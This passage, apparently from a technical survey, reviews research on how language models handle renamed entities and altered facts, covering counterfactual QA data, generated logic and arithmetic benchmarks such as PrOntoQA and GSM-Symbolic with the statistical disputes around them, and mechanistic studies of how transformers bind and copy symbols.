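The remedy lowered the reader's score by six points on questions it had seen in training, where memory helps most, and raised it by about seven points on new questions with unfamiliar answers. A reader that relied less on remembered answers was better at finding new ones, even in unaltered passages.

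Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. If "Brazil" replaced "Ukraine" in a passage about a country bordering Belarus and Romania, the correct output was "Brazil" for the passage and "Ukraine" for memory. They also included empty and irrelevant passages, for which the passage answer should be "unanswerable".

Before this training, ordinary T5 followed 66.8% of the altered passages. Adding altered passages to its training raised this to 79.6%, and also adding unanswerable passages raised it to 85.0%. Accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 79.3% to 78.3%. These figures are for versions that gave a single answer, and the two-answer version did almost as well.

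The two kinds of training data worked best together. A single-answer model trained on unanswerable passages but no altered ones recognised an irrelevant passage 27.7% of the time, compared with 99.3% for a model trained on both. The two-answer models gave identical answers on more than 90% of altered passages when trained on only one of the two kinds, and on 18.5% when trained on both.

The answers from memory were much less reliable. Given an empty passage, the two-answer model recalled the right answer 31.1% of the time, and only 7.4% when that answer had not occurred in fine-tuning. Aharoni and colleagues note that the model strongly tended to repeat answers from fine-tuning. With an altered passage, recall rose to 44.7%, possibly because the rest of the passage provided hints. The second answer therefore did not reflect the model's memory alone. The gains on altered passages may also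 be somewhat inflated, since the same substitution method produced the training and test examples.

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, used similar training data for a different goal. They wanted a model to follow a relevant passage even when it contradicted the model's memory, but to answer from memory when the passage was irrelevant. The model in *DisentQA* had to give "unanswerable" as its passage-based answer when the passage was irrelevant. Both policies are reasonable, so a tester needs to know which one a model was trained on before marking an answer from memory as wrong.

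By 2026, researchers could produce such data on a much larger scale. *Faithfulness-QA* has 99,094 altered questions, about half from SQuAD and half from TriviaQA. The software dropped 43% of the 174,640 questions it started with, mostly because it could not match the answer to a recognised name. An AI agent carried out the research and drafted the paper, while people supervised, checked and revised it.

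The paper reports that all 200 examples in a random sample passed four automatic checks, such as whether the new name was in the passage and the old one was gone. The checks did not cover whether the passages were grammatical or made sense, and the sample came only from the SQuAD half. In one printed example, an actor is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the passage also mentions the "Amritsar White Sox". In another, the new answer is Sri Lanka, but the altered passage as printed still names the Maldives.

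The paper lists six limitations:

- The software does not update pronouns or shortened names that refer to the replaced entity.
- No language model checks whether the altered passage contradicts itself.
- Some substitutions are implausible, as in the Illinois example.
- Three of the eight types of entity have fewer than 5,000 possible replacements.
- All the data is in English.
- Nobody has yet trained or tested a model on it.

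The dataset's value is still unknown. The earlier experiments suggest that training on it would make a model follow passages more often, but they don't show whether the model would also accept false documents that it should question. Current models already follow a lone false sentence nearly every time, and Jeripity Venkata warns that this makes them easy to correct but vulnerable to fluent misinformation. The dataset has 99,094 false passages and none that a model should reject, so nothing in it would teach a model to be more cautious.

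## Renamed logic and arithmetic problems, from 2022

Researchers who test a large language model on published questions usually cannot tell whether its pretraining data included those questions and their answers. For example, GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school arithmetic problems, is so widely used that models may well have trained on some of its test questions, and a high score could therefore partly reflect recall.

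This made generated problems attractive again. A template, which is a question with slots for names and numbers, can produce thousands of versions that nobody has published. Testers can also measure how much a model's accuracy varies between versions. But a new version changes only the names and numbers, so a model that has memorised the solution to the published problem may be able to reuse its steps.

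### True, false and invented categories

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) uses generated logic problems to separate reasoning from recall. In one problem from its dataset, PrOntoQA, every cat is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous, and Fae is a cat. The model must judge whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. Deriving the answer takes two hops, from cat to carnivore and from carnivore to not herbivorous, but a model that has learned from its training data what cats eat could skip both.

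The program therefore writes three versions of such problems:

| Version | Category names | Typical statement | Remembered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Real | All cats are carnivores | Support the answer |
| False | Real, arranged at random | All mammals are cats | Often conflict with the text |
| Invented | Made up | Every wumpus is a yumpus | Are of no use |

The models had to write out their reasoning, unlike the BERT models trained on SimpleLogic, and a program checked each step. Saparov and He varied the number of hops and the order of the sentences, with 400 problems in each setting. Only the largest version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had built from GPT-3, did better than chance.

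That model did much better with true categories than with the other two kinds. Its accuracy on true categories was no lower at five hops than at three, because it could use facts from its training to skip steps. On five-hop problems with invented categories, its accuracy fell to chance when the sentences were in the reverse of the order the proof needed.

The model did about as well with false categories as with invented ones, or slightly worse. If unfamiliar words had been its main difficulty, real words should have helped even in false statements. The model therefore did better on the true version because the facts were familiar, rather than because the words were.

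*How to think step-by-step* (2024) found a different pattern in a smaller model, Llama-2-7B. It used a simplified form of PrOntoQA and counted an answer as correct only if every written step was also correct. The model scored 52.5% with false categories and 35.9% with invented ones, so the invented words themselves seem to have lowered its score.

The written steps also show where InstructGPT's proofs went wrong. On five-hop problems with invented categories, about 93% of its steps were of the kind a correct proof needs. When a proof failed, the first mistake was usually a valid step that didn't help reach the conclusion. For instance, from "Fae is a carnivore" a model might conclude that Fae is a mammal, which is true but doesn't help determine whether she is herbivorous. InstructGPT could apply a rule to a category it had never encountered, but it often chose the wrong rule next. A tester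 who saw only the accuracy scores could easily have concluded that the model couldn't handle new names.

### People are affected by content too

People also reason better about some subjects than others, which psychologists call a content effect. Many people accept the argument that if all students read and some readers write essays, then some students write essays. Far fewer accept it when "are professors" replaces "write essays", although the form is the same. Both arguments are invalid, because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, might all be non-students.

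In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave three kinds of newly written problems to people and to five language models: Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5.

The easiest problems were simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. People and models were both highly accurate, and content had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

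Content strongly affected how people and all five models judged arguments like the one about students. Both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. When invented words replaced the real ones, the PaLM 2 models still distinguished valid from invalid arguments fairly well, but GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla were strongly biased towards calling everything valid.

The hardest problems were versions of the Wason selection task. In the classic version, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, a person has to turn over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose the 3 instead of the 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

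The human participants did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people. They also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

These results weaken a common argument that language models do not reason, which is that their accuracy depends on what a problem is about, whereas the logic does not. Lampinen and colleagues reply that this treats reasoning as the manipulation of symbols without meaning, a standard that people also fail to meet. Concluding from a content effect alone that a model does not reason would mean concluding the same about people.

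The reply has limits. Similar scores do not show that people and models use similar processes, and they made somewhat different mistakes on the card task. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that models may have learned some of these errors by imitating human-written text. A content effect is still a defect in a system meant to check arguments, even if people show it too.

The reply also applies only to changes that affect how believable or familiar a problem is. Nobody has a strong prior belief about whether Sophie or Amina owns 62 toys, so if changing Sophie to Amina makes a model add wrongly, the human content effect does little to excuse the error.

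### One arithmetic template, worked by hand

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) tested this kind of change on a large scale in *GSM-Symbolic*, turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates. The table gives a shortened version of one about a collection of toys, with illustrative names and new numbers.

| Version | Owner | Blocks | Stuffed animals | Rings | Total after buying a tube of balls | Balls in the tube |
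|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | Sophie | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 62 − 48 = 14 |
| New name | Amina | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 62 − 48 = 14 |
| New numbers | Sophie | 64 | 37 | 85 | 301 | 301 − 186 = 115 |
| Both | Amina | 64 | 37 | 85 | 301 | 301 − 186 = 115 |

All four versions require the same steps: add the three known amounts and subtract the sum from the total.

In the bAbI story about the football, changing "kitchen" to "cafe" also changed the right answer. Here a new name leaves the answer at 14, so a model that has memorised "14" can still get the renamed version right. New numbers make that answer wrong, but they also change the arithmetic, so a larger drop in accuracy could come from memorisation or from harder sums.

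Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each question, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, each time showing the model eight solved examples first. The table gives the results for some of these models, with the standard deviation of each model's 50 scores.

| Model | 100 original questions | Average of 50 new sets | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
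| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.6 points |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 3.5 points |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 points |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 2.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 points |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 points |

The gap between a model's best and worst sets could be large, at more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

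Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names. When only names changed, including names of places, foods and currencies, scores centred close to the original. New numbers lowered the average and increased the spread, and changing both names and numbers had the largest effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues still found the variation with new names "striking and concerning", because they would not expect it from a pupil who understood the mathematics. They hypothesised that current models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

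### Which drops exceed chance

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) disputed how much the spread matters and how strong the evidence for a drop is.

Some spread is inevitable unless a model never slips. If a model has the same probability p of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score, in percentage points, is

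10 × √(p(1 − p))

For Gemma2-9B, with p at 0.791, this calculation gives 4.1 points, compared with the 3.0 that Mirzadeh and colleagues measured. For GPT-4o it gives 2.2, compared with 1.9. The scores varied less than predicted, probably because some templates are reliably easy for a model and others reliably hard.

The original scores are also uncertain, because each comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88 out of 100, for example, is compatible with a true accuracy from about 80% to 93%, a range that includes its average of 82.1% on the new sets.

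Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new questions: Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2. One, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. The other 21 showed no significant difference.

Two of those four results are doubtful. The results table in *GSM-Symbolic* gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new questions, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. It does the same for the two versions of Llama3-8b, which scored 61% and 74%. These look like copying errors, so the 24-point fall for Gemma-7b and the 14-point rise for Llama3-8b may not be real.

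The other models showed no significant difference, but with so few original questions, a true drop of six points would often go undetected. Ivanova and colleagues therefore also tested whether scores tended to fall across models. Many of the 25 models are close relatives, so they used one from each of seven families. With the largest model from each family, the p-value was 0.047, meaning that a difference at least this strong would arise 4.7% of the time if there were no real tendency. With the smallest models, it was 0.078. The researchers call this weak evidence of a general decline.

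In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) later got better data by rerunning 20 of the open models, which gave them the result for every question. Their statistical analysis allowed each template to have its own difficulty, which accounted for the link between an original question and its 50 variants.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. Gemma-7b was not among them, though it surely would have been if its accuracy had really halved. The results are not corrected for multiple testing, but chance alone would produce only about one significant result in 20 tests on average, so the drop seems to be real for some small models.

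### Were the new sums harder?

The toy template suggests that they were. The original question had a total of 62 and an answer of 14, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500 and answers between 85 and 200, so it could never generate that question.

To estimate the effect, Ivanova and colleagues gave two models plain addition problems and measured how accuracy fell as the numbers grew. They then calculated each model's chance of getting all three operations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 86.6% with numbers close to the originals and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. The calculation covers a single template and treats subtraction as addition, so it shows only that harder sums could explain much of a drop.

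Długosz and colleagues checked the whole dataset and found that its numbers were significantly larger than those in the original questions. They then gave each question a score for the size of its numbers:

γ = the sum of log₁₀(n) over every whole number n in the question

The numbers in the original toy problem (31, 8, 9 and 62) give a γ of 5.1, and those in the new version (64, 37, 85 and 301) give a γ of 7.8. Adding γ to the analysis shows whether a model still does worse on new versions after accounting for the size of the numbers. With γ included, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

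Długosz and colleagues also tried four other ways of presenting the solved examples. For Phi-2, the drop remained when the examples were in ordinary language but disappeared when the model had to write a short program, which a computer then ran. This suggests that Phi-2 could set up the calculation but had trouble carrying it out. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematics, larger numbers explained little of the drop, which appeared only with the original format. They found no explanation for the drop in these two models except the reuse of learned patterns.

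The 20 models all have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent. The results therefore provide little evidence about how today's leading models respond to new names and numbers.

### The reply, and the standard of an ideal reasoner

Mirzadeh and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper. Their own test had found a significant drop for the great majority of the models they examined. They compared the 50 new scores with the original score but treated the original score as exact, ignoring the uncertainty from having only 100 questions. They accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues.

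Their main defence is that those assumptions are the wrong ones for studying reasoning. In their view, someone who truly understands a problem does not have a 79% chance of solving it. Such a person should solve every renamed version of a problem they can solve and fail every renamed version of one they cannot. In symbols, with o for the original question and x for a version with new names,

P(x right | o right) = 1

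P(x right | o wrong) = 0

Gemma2-9b did not behave this way, even when only the names changed. This comparison is more informative than the averages because it is made question by question, with the numbers unchanged. The model was inconsistent, but a model that reasons properly and occasionally slips would be too, so the result is weak evidence that Gemma2-9b was matching memorised patterns. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people also slip, but believe they very rarely do so on such simple problems.

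Their reply on arithmetic is stronger. They extracted the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. For solutions with four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about two points, but the score fell by eight. Długosz and colleagues also found that larger numbers do not account for Gemma-2-9b's drop. Arithmetic therefore looks like a good explanation for Phi-2's drop but a poor one for Gemma 2's.

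Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, also began by assuming that models reason genuinely, then tested whether their answers contradicted this. A model has token bias if superficial features of the wording sway its answer when the logic is unchanged. They used syllogisms and problems based on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. They concluded that models' success on classic problems depends largely on recognising superficial patterns.

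A model that fails such a test may still do some reasoning, just as Gemma2-9b may despite its inconsistency. The people in the study by Lampinen and colleagues would probably fail it too.

Mirzadeh and colleagues got the most striking result in *GSM-Symbolic* by adding an irrelevant remark to each problem, rather than by renaming. One remark, for example, was that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted the five. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1%, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop was significant for every model.

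*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Since the original problems with added remarks were not public, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks. The accuracy drops were again large. GPT-5.5 then removed every remark that a sensible reader might have taken as relevant. On the 117 of 945 problems that remained, the models lost at most two points, too little to distinguish from zero. A set of 117 problems could miss a small effect, and the two models that screened the remarks often disagreed. But much of the original drop may have come from models making reasonable guesses about why a question would include a remark, such as one about small kiwis.

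### Planning with obscured names

Planning problems also make it hard to separate reasoning from familiarity. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a model has to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Saparov and He discuss a 2022 study by Valmeekam and colleagues in which language models did badly on such problems. They point out that a model can learn much about Blocksworld in pretraining, so even a correct plan might come partly from recall.

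Mystery Blocksworld obscures the names in Blocksworld. As in the football story, consistent renaming leaves the reasoning unchanged, so a model that solves only the ordinary version must rely partly on the familiar words.

Words such as "stack" and "block" can help a model even without a memorised plan, because they cue the rule that a block must be clear before it can move. With obscured names, the model has to get every such rule from the problem's text and keep applying it. Saparov and He raise a similar point about ordinary Blocksworld, where a model could fail because it reasons poorly or because it loses track of how the world changes. Worse performance with obscured names therefore shows that a model depends on familiar words, but not which part of planning they help with.

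### Close variants in 2026

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied a related test to current models. They wrote 136 simple questions and three close variants of each, for a total of 544. More than half include an image. Typical tasks are to count the mugs in a picture or follow an object through a series of moves.

Each model answered every question six times. The main score is the chance that a model gets all four versions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. For one question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is

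C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. With six correct answers this is 1, but with five it is only 5/15, or one third. The score for a family of four questions is the product of its four results. A single wrong answer out of 24 therefore cuts the family's score from 100% to 33%.

| Model | Single answers | All four versions, four times each |
|---|---|---|
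| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Much of the gap between the columns arises because even a small error rate compounds over 16 answers. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8% of individual answers right, so if its errors were spread at random, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It scores 92.4% because its errors are concentrated in a few questions.

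The variants only partly resemble entity substitution. Some rename people or things, but others reorder clauses or change the layout of an image, and the right answer sometimes changes too. Kelly and colleagues do not report results for the renamed questions separately, so their results cannot show how much renaming alone lowers accuracy.

Kelly and colleagues wrote new originals as well as the variants, whereas GSM-Symbolic took its originals from GSM8K. The originals and variants were about equally hard. For the 12 best models, consistency on the two differed by at most 4.5 points, as one would expect if there was no familiar version to remember.

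A variant could still be much harder than the others in its family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions together produced 11 failures. Human reviewers had judged that all four had the same logic, but they were not equally hard for the models.

Most of the errors had little to do with names, since about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. About 8% were closer to the failures that entity substitution tests for. In most of these, a model gave the standard answer to a well-known puzzle after a detail had changed, or accepted a false premise.

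Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it, and they chose the variants in a similar way. This selection makes the scores worse than they would be on everyday tasks, but it did not directly target most of the models in the final test, which came out later.

Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper or a blank notepad, and Kelly and colleagues kept the question only if at least three answered correctly. On the questions they kept, 9.2% of the human answers were still wrong, and the reviewers attributed all of those errors to the person rather than the question. The tasks differ from GSM8K's, but the result casts doubt on the assumption of Mirzadeh and colleagues that people rarely make mistakes on simple problems. Nobody tested people on the variants, so there is no human score for getting all four versions right.

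## How a transformer carries a rule over to a new symbol, from 2023

A renaming test can show that a model's answers depend on names, but it doesn't show how a network trained on some names could apply what it learned to others. Since 2023, researchers have proved results about when simplified networks can do this, and have altered the internal activity of trained models to see what depends on a particular name.

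Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. Units called attention heads then move information between tokens. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors of two tokens, a head computes

match score = xᵢ · (A xⱼ)

information passed from j to i = weight × B xⱼ

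where A and B are tables of numbers learned in training, and the weights come from applying softmax to the match scores. At the end, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing that token's vector with the network's output. Many models use the same table of vectors for reading and for writing.

### Telling AA from AB

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) used what they call template tasks to study new names. They filled the placeholders in a template with symbols from one alphabet in training and another in testing, always giving different placeholders different symbols.

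The simplest task is to judge whether two symbols are the same. The template αα has the label +1, and αβ has the label −1. A model might train on AA, BB, AB and BA, then have to label CC and CD. The labels are numbers, so the model never has to output a new symbol.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network without attention, fails this test however much data it trains on. Their MLP has separate input weights for each symbol at each position. No training example contains C or D, so the weights for "C in second place" and "D in second place" keep their random starting values. The network's output, averaged over random starts, is therefore the same value a for CC and CD. The correct outputs are +1 and −1, so the larger of the two squared errors, (a − 1)² and (a + 1)², is at least 1, which is no better than always answering 0.

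Attention avoids this problem because it compares the symbols within a string. If a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0, comparing each symbol in AA with itself and with the other symbol gives four 1s. The same comparisons in AB give two 1s and two 0s, because each symbol matches only itself. CC gives the same four scores as AA, and CD the same as AB, even if C and D are new.

The main theorem covers any finite set of templates that no string can match two of. For a string of unseen symbols, the difference between the model's output and the right label is at most

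C√(log(1/δ) / n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn). Here n is the number of training examples, δ is a chosen risk of failure, and C and c are constants that depend on the task and the network's settings. The variety of the data is ρ, which is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol appears in an example of a given template.

If αβ draws on m equally likely symbols, each symbol appears in 2/m of the examples, so ρ is m/2. Quadrupling the number of symbols halves the second term, while adding examples that use the same few symbols shrinks only the first. Because the formula is an upper limit, it guarantees success with enough varied data but doesn't prove that a transformer trained on few symbols will fail.

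The proof also applies to a very simple transformer, with one layer of unlimited width, in which training changes only the final weights. In experiments, small transformers that trained all their weights also improved on new symbols as the data grew, but they needed a lot of data for such easy tasks. The researchers then replaced A with A + aI in each head, where a is one trainable number and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. This adds a(xᵢ · xⱼ) to the match score, so the head responds directly to whether two tokens are the same. On several tasks, this change cut the data needed by about a factor of ten.

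How varied the data is depends on more than the size of the alphabet. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, extended the guarantee to models that only have to choose the right label. Training examples interfere with one another when they share symbols, and Guan and Bradic show that the pattern of this overlap matters as well as its average rate. With ten symbols, two strings of the type αα share a symbol 10% of the time and two of the type αβ do so 38% of the time, a difference that the single number ρ, which is 5 here, does not capture.

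### Why print("dog") is harder

Suppose a model learns to predict what short programs print. The template is print("α") and the answer is α. If "dog" never appeared in training, the model has to answer print("dog") with a symbol it was never trained to output. Unlike the early memory networks, which had fixed answer lists, it has an output vector for "dog", but that vector is untrained.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues reduce the problem to its core, in which the input is one token and the right output is the same token. With only one token to attend to, the attention weight is always 1. The score for answering y to input x is then

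score(y | x) = w_y · (B w_x)

where w_x and w_y are the two tokens' vectors, each of length 1. Suppose B starts near zero and the model trains on "cat", for which it should answer "cat". Leaving aside a smaller push against the other words, one training step of size η changes B to

B + η w_cat w_catᵀ

This raises the score for answering "cat" to "cat" by η(w_cat · w_cat)², which is η, but raises the score for answering "dog" to "dog" by only η(w_cat · w_dog)². That second square averages 1/100 for random vectors of 100 numbers and 1/1,000 for random vectors of 1,000 numbers. Learning to copy "cat" therefore barely helps the model copy "dog", and it helps less as the vectors get longer. The theorem states that in the limit of very long vectors, the error on an unseen symbol does not start to fall when the training error does. In the experiments, transformers with longer vectors were also worse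 at copying new symbols.

The repair is to replace B with B + bI, where b is another trainable number. The score becomes

score(y | x) = w_y · (B w_x) + b(w_y · w_x)

Training on "cat" now increases b, because w_cat · w_cat is 1. When the input is "dog", the same b adds its full value to the score for the answer "dog" and barely changes the scores for other answers, because their vectors are nearly orthogonal to the vector for "dog".

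The researchers added both numbers to every attention head of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which added 288 parameters to the model's 117 million. They trained it from scratch on Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. These gains are modest, and the task mostly isn't about reasoning.

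The copying theorem describes only the start of training in a network with a single attention layer, so it doesn't show that a deep model can never learn to copy. It also concerns entirely new tokens, whereas "zorvat" is made up of familiar ones.

### Several new symbols at once

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found in *To See the Unseen* that the repair is not enough when a problem contains more than one new symbol. Their models had to solve logic problems such as "If U1 then U2. Facts: U1. Query: U2?" and write out the reasoning, which required copying the right symbol at each step.

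Neither U1 nor U2 is ever a correct answer in training, so every example pushes their output vectors in almost the same direction. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls all weights towards zero, meanwhile shrinks whatever difference the two vectors started with. Lazić and colleagues prove that after each step of ordinary gradient descent,

new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × old distance

where η is the step size, λ is the strength of the weight decay, r is the greatest possible length of the network's output vector, and p is the highest probability that the model still gives either symbol on a training example. As the model fits its data, p approaches zero and the distance shrinks. If ηλ is 0.001 and p is negligible, at most 37% of the distance remains after 1,000 steps, and less than 1% after 5,000.

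This undermines the repair with b, which relies on different words having nearly unrelated vectors. If U1 and U2 have almost the same vector, raising the score of one raises the other almost as much. A combination of three measures worked: an extra attention head just for copying, many different symbols in training, and either freezing the token vectors or resetting them periodically.

The same collapse occurs in Gemma 3, a family of open Google models whose vocabulary includes 99 deliberately unused tokens. Lazić and colleagues found that these tokens' vectors were a poor starting point for fine-tuning. A tester who used two of the tokens as invented names could mistake this defect for a failure of reasoning.

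### Networks built to ignore names

Another approach is to keep the network from learning particular names. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2024) splits each symbol's vector into two parts. One part is learned and shared by all interchangeable symbols, which marks them as the same kind of thing. The other part is random and different for each symbol, so the network can tell them apart. Because the random parts are redrawn at every training step, the network can't tie what it learns to a particular symbol, and a new symbol needs only a new random part.

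A 2023 study tested whether a transformer can carry a rule over to a new symbol, using temporal logic, which describes how the truth of statements changes over time. Given a formula such as "a is true now and b is true at the next step", the network must produce a sequence of states that satisfies it. One experiment renamed the statements in the training data so that they always first appeared in the same order in the answer. The order had no logical significance, but a network could learn to rely on it.

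| Network | Training data | Correct | Consistency under renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors | Original | 98.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary vectors | Fixed order | 34.1% | 40.9% |
| Ordinary vectors, random renaming in training | Fixed order | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Partly random vectors | Fixed order | 95.9% | 98.3% |

On formulas with five statements, random renaming scored slightly better than the new vectors on alpha-covariance, the measure of consistency used here. Hermann and colleagues had used random renaming on news stories in 2015. The new vectors did better when formulas contained more symbols than those in the training data. After training on at most five statements, the network with partly random vectors got 90.8% right on a test that went up to ten, well ahead of random renaming and slightly behind a network trained on all ten. On a similar test in propositional logic, it scored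 77.7%.

However, its consistency on formulas with ten statements was only 28.3%. Some of that inconsistency is harmless, since a formula can have several correct answers and the network may give a different one after a renaming. But random vectors make a network treat names only approximately alike. Işık and Li later designed a transformer that guarantees identical treatment. It processes a separate copy of the input for each interchangeable symbol, using the same weights for every copy, so renaming the symbols in the input always renames the output in the same way.

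Işık and colleagues note that someone must list the interchangeable symbols in advance, and that their method requires training a model from scratch. The method is also unsuitable for most ordinary text. Swapping "electricity bill" and "water bill" might not change how a program runs, but it would badly mislead a reader.

### How models keep Alice and Bob apart

Ordinary language models have none of these additions, yet they often correctly answer questions about new combinations of names. To do so, they must record which facts belong to which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this by giving models texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asking which city Bob lives in.

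They proposed that the model adds a label to each word's internal vector, and that the two members of a pair get matching labels:

vector at "France" = f(France) + label 1

vector at "Thailand" = f(Thailand) + label 2

To test this, they estimated the difference between the labels by averaging over 500 samples. They then added this difference at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand" in LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. If the idea is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

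| Change to the model's activity | Correct about Alice | Correct about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size, for countries | 98% | 100% |

An answer counts as correct if it matches the original text, so scores near zero mean that the pairs had switched. Exchanging both sets of labels restored the original pairs, as expected if the model matches people to countries by label.

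The averaging removes whatever is specific to one name, so these labels work for names in general. They also work across subjects. With three people in the text, where guessing would score 33%, labels estimated from the same task gave 88% accuracy, compared with 80% for labels from texts about fruit, 71% for coloured shapes and 47% for short biographies.

Feng and Steinhardt found such labels in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They also found a question-answering task on which the model linked entities and attributes in a different way. Most of their texts were only two or three sentences long, with single-token names.

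### Longer lists depend more on the names

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups of entities. They ran a model on two texts, then copied its activity at the last token of text 2 into its run on text 1:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What each person loves | Ann: ale, Joe: jam, Pete: pie, Tim: tea | Joe: ale, Ann: pie, Pete: jam, Tim: tea |
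| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

After the copying, the answer to text 1 shows what the activity contained. If the answer is "jam", the activity pointed to the second pair in the list. If it is "ale", the activity pointed to whatever goes with Ann, and if it is "pie", directly to the word "pie".

Models used the order of the pairs, the name in the question and the direct pointer. They relied mostly on order at the start and end of a long list. In the middle, order explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour, and the model relied more on the name or the pointer. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though the researchers ran all ten tasks on only two of them.

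A formula that combines the three methods scored 0.95 at predicting a model's answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A formula based only on order scored 0.44, and treating all the answers as equally likely scored 0.50.

Using the name in the question is compatible with the renaming formula, since the model could look up "Amina" in the same way as "Ann". The model must still tell the names apart, so rare names with similar vectors may cause more trouble in the middle of a long list than in a text with two people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test this, but they did add filler sentences between the pairs. With up to 10,000 tokens of filler, the name in the question had less influence and information about order became less precise.

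### Roles without names

Carrying a rule over to new words also requires a model to represent a word's role separately from the word. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B sequences of random English words that followed one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. After "lamp river lamp" and "chair moon chair", for instance, the model should complete "glass road" with "glass". Llama gave the right word 95% of the time.

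The researchers compared sequences such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but "lamp" has role A in the first and role B in the second. When the researchers copied the output of certain attention heads at the last word from one sequence into the other, the model shifted towards the answer for the source sequence's pattern. The last word was the same in both, so the copied output must have carried its role.

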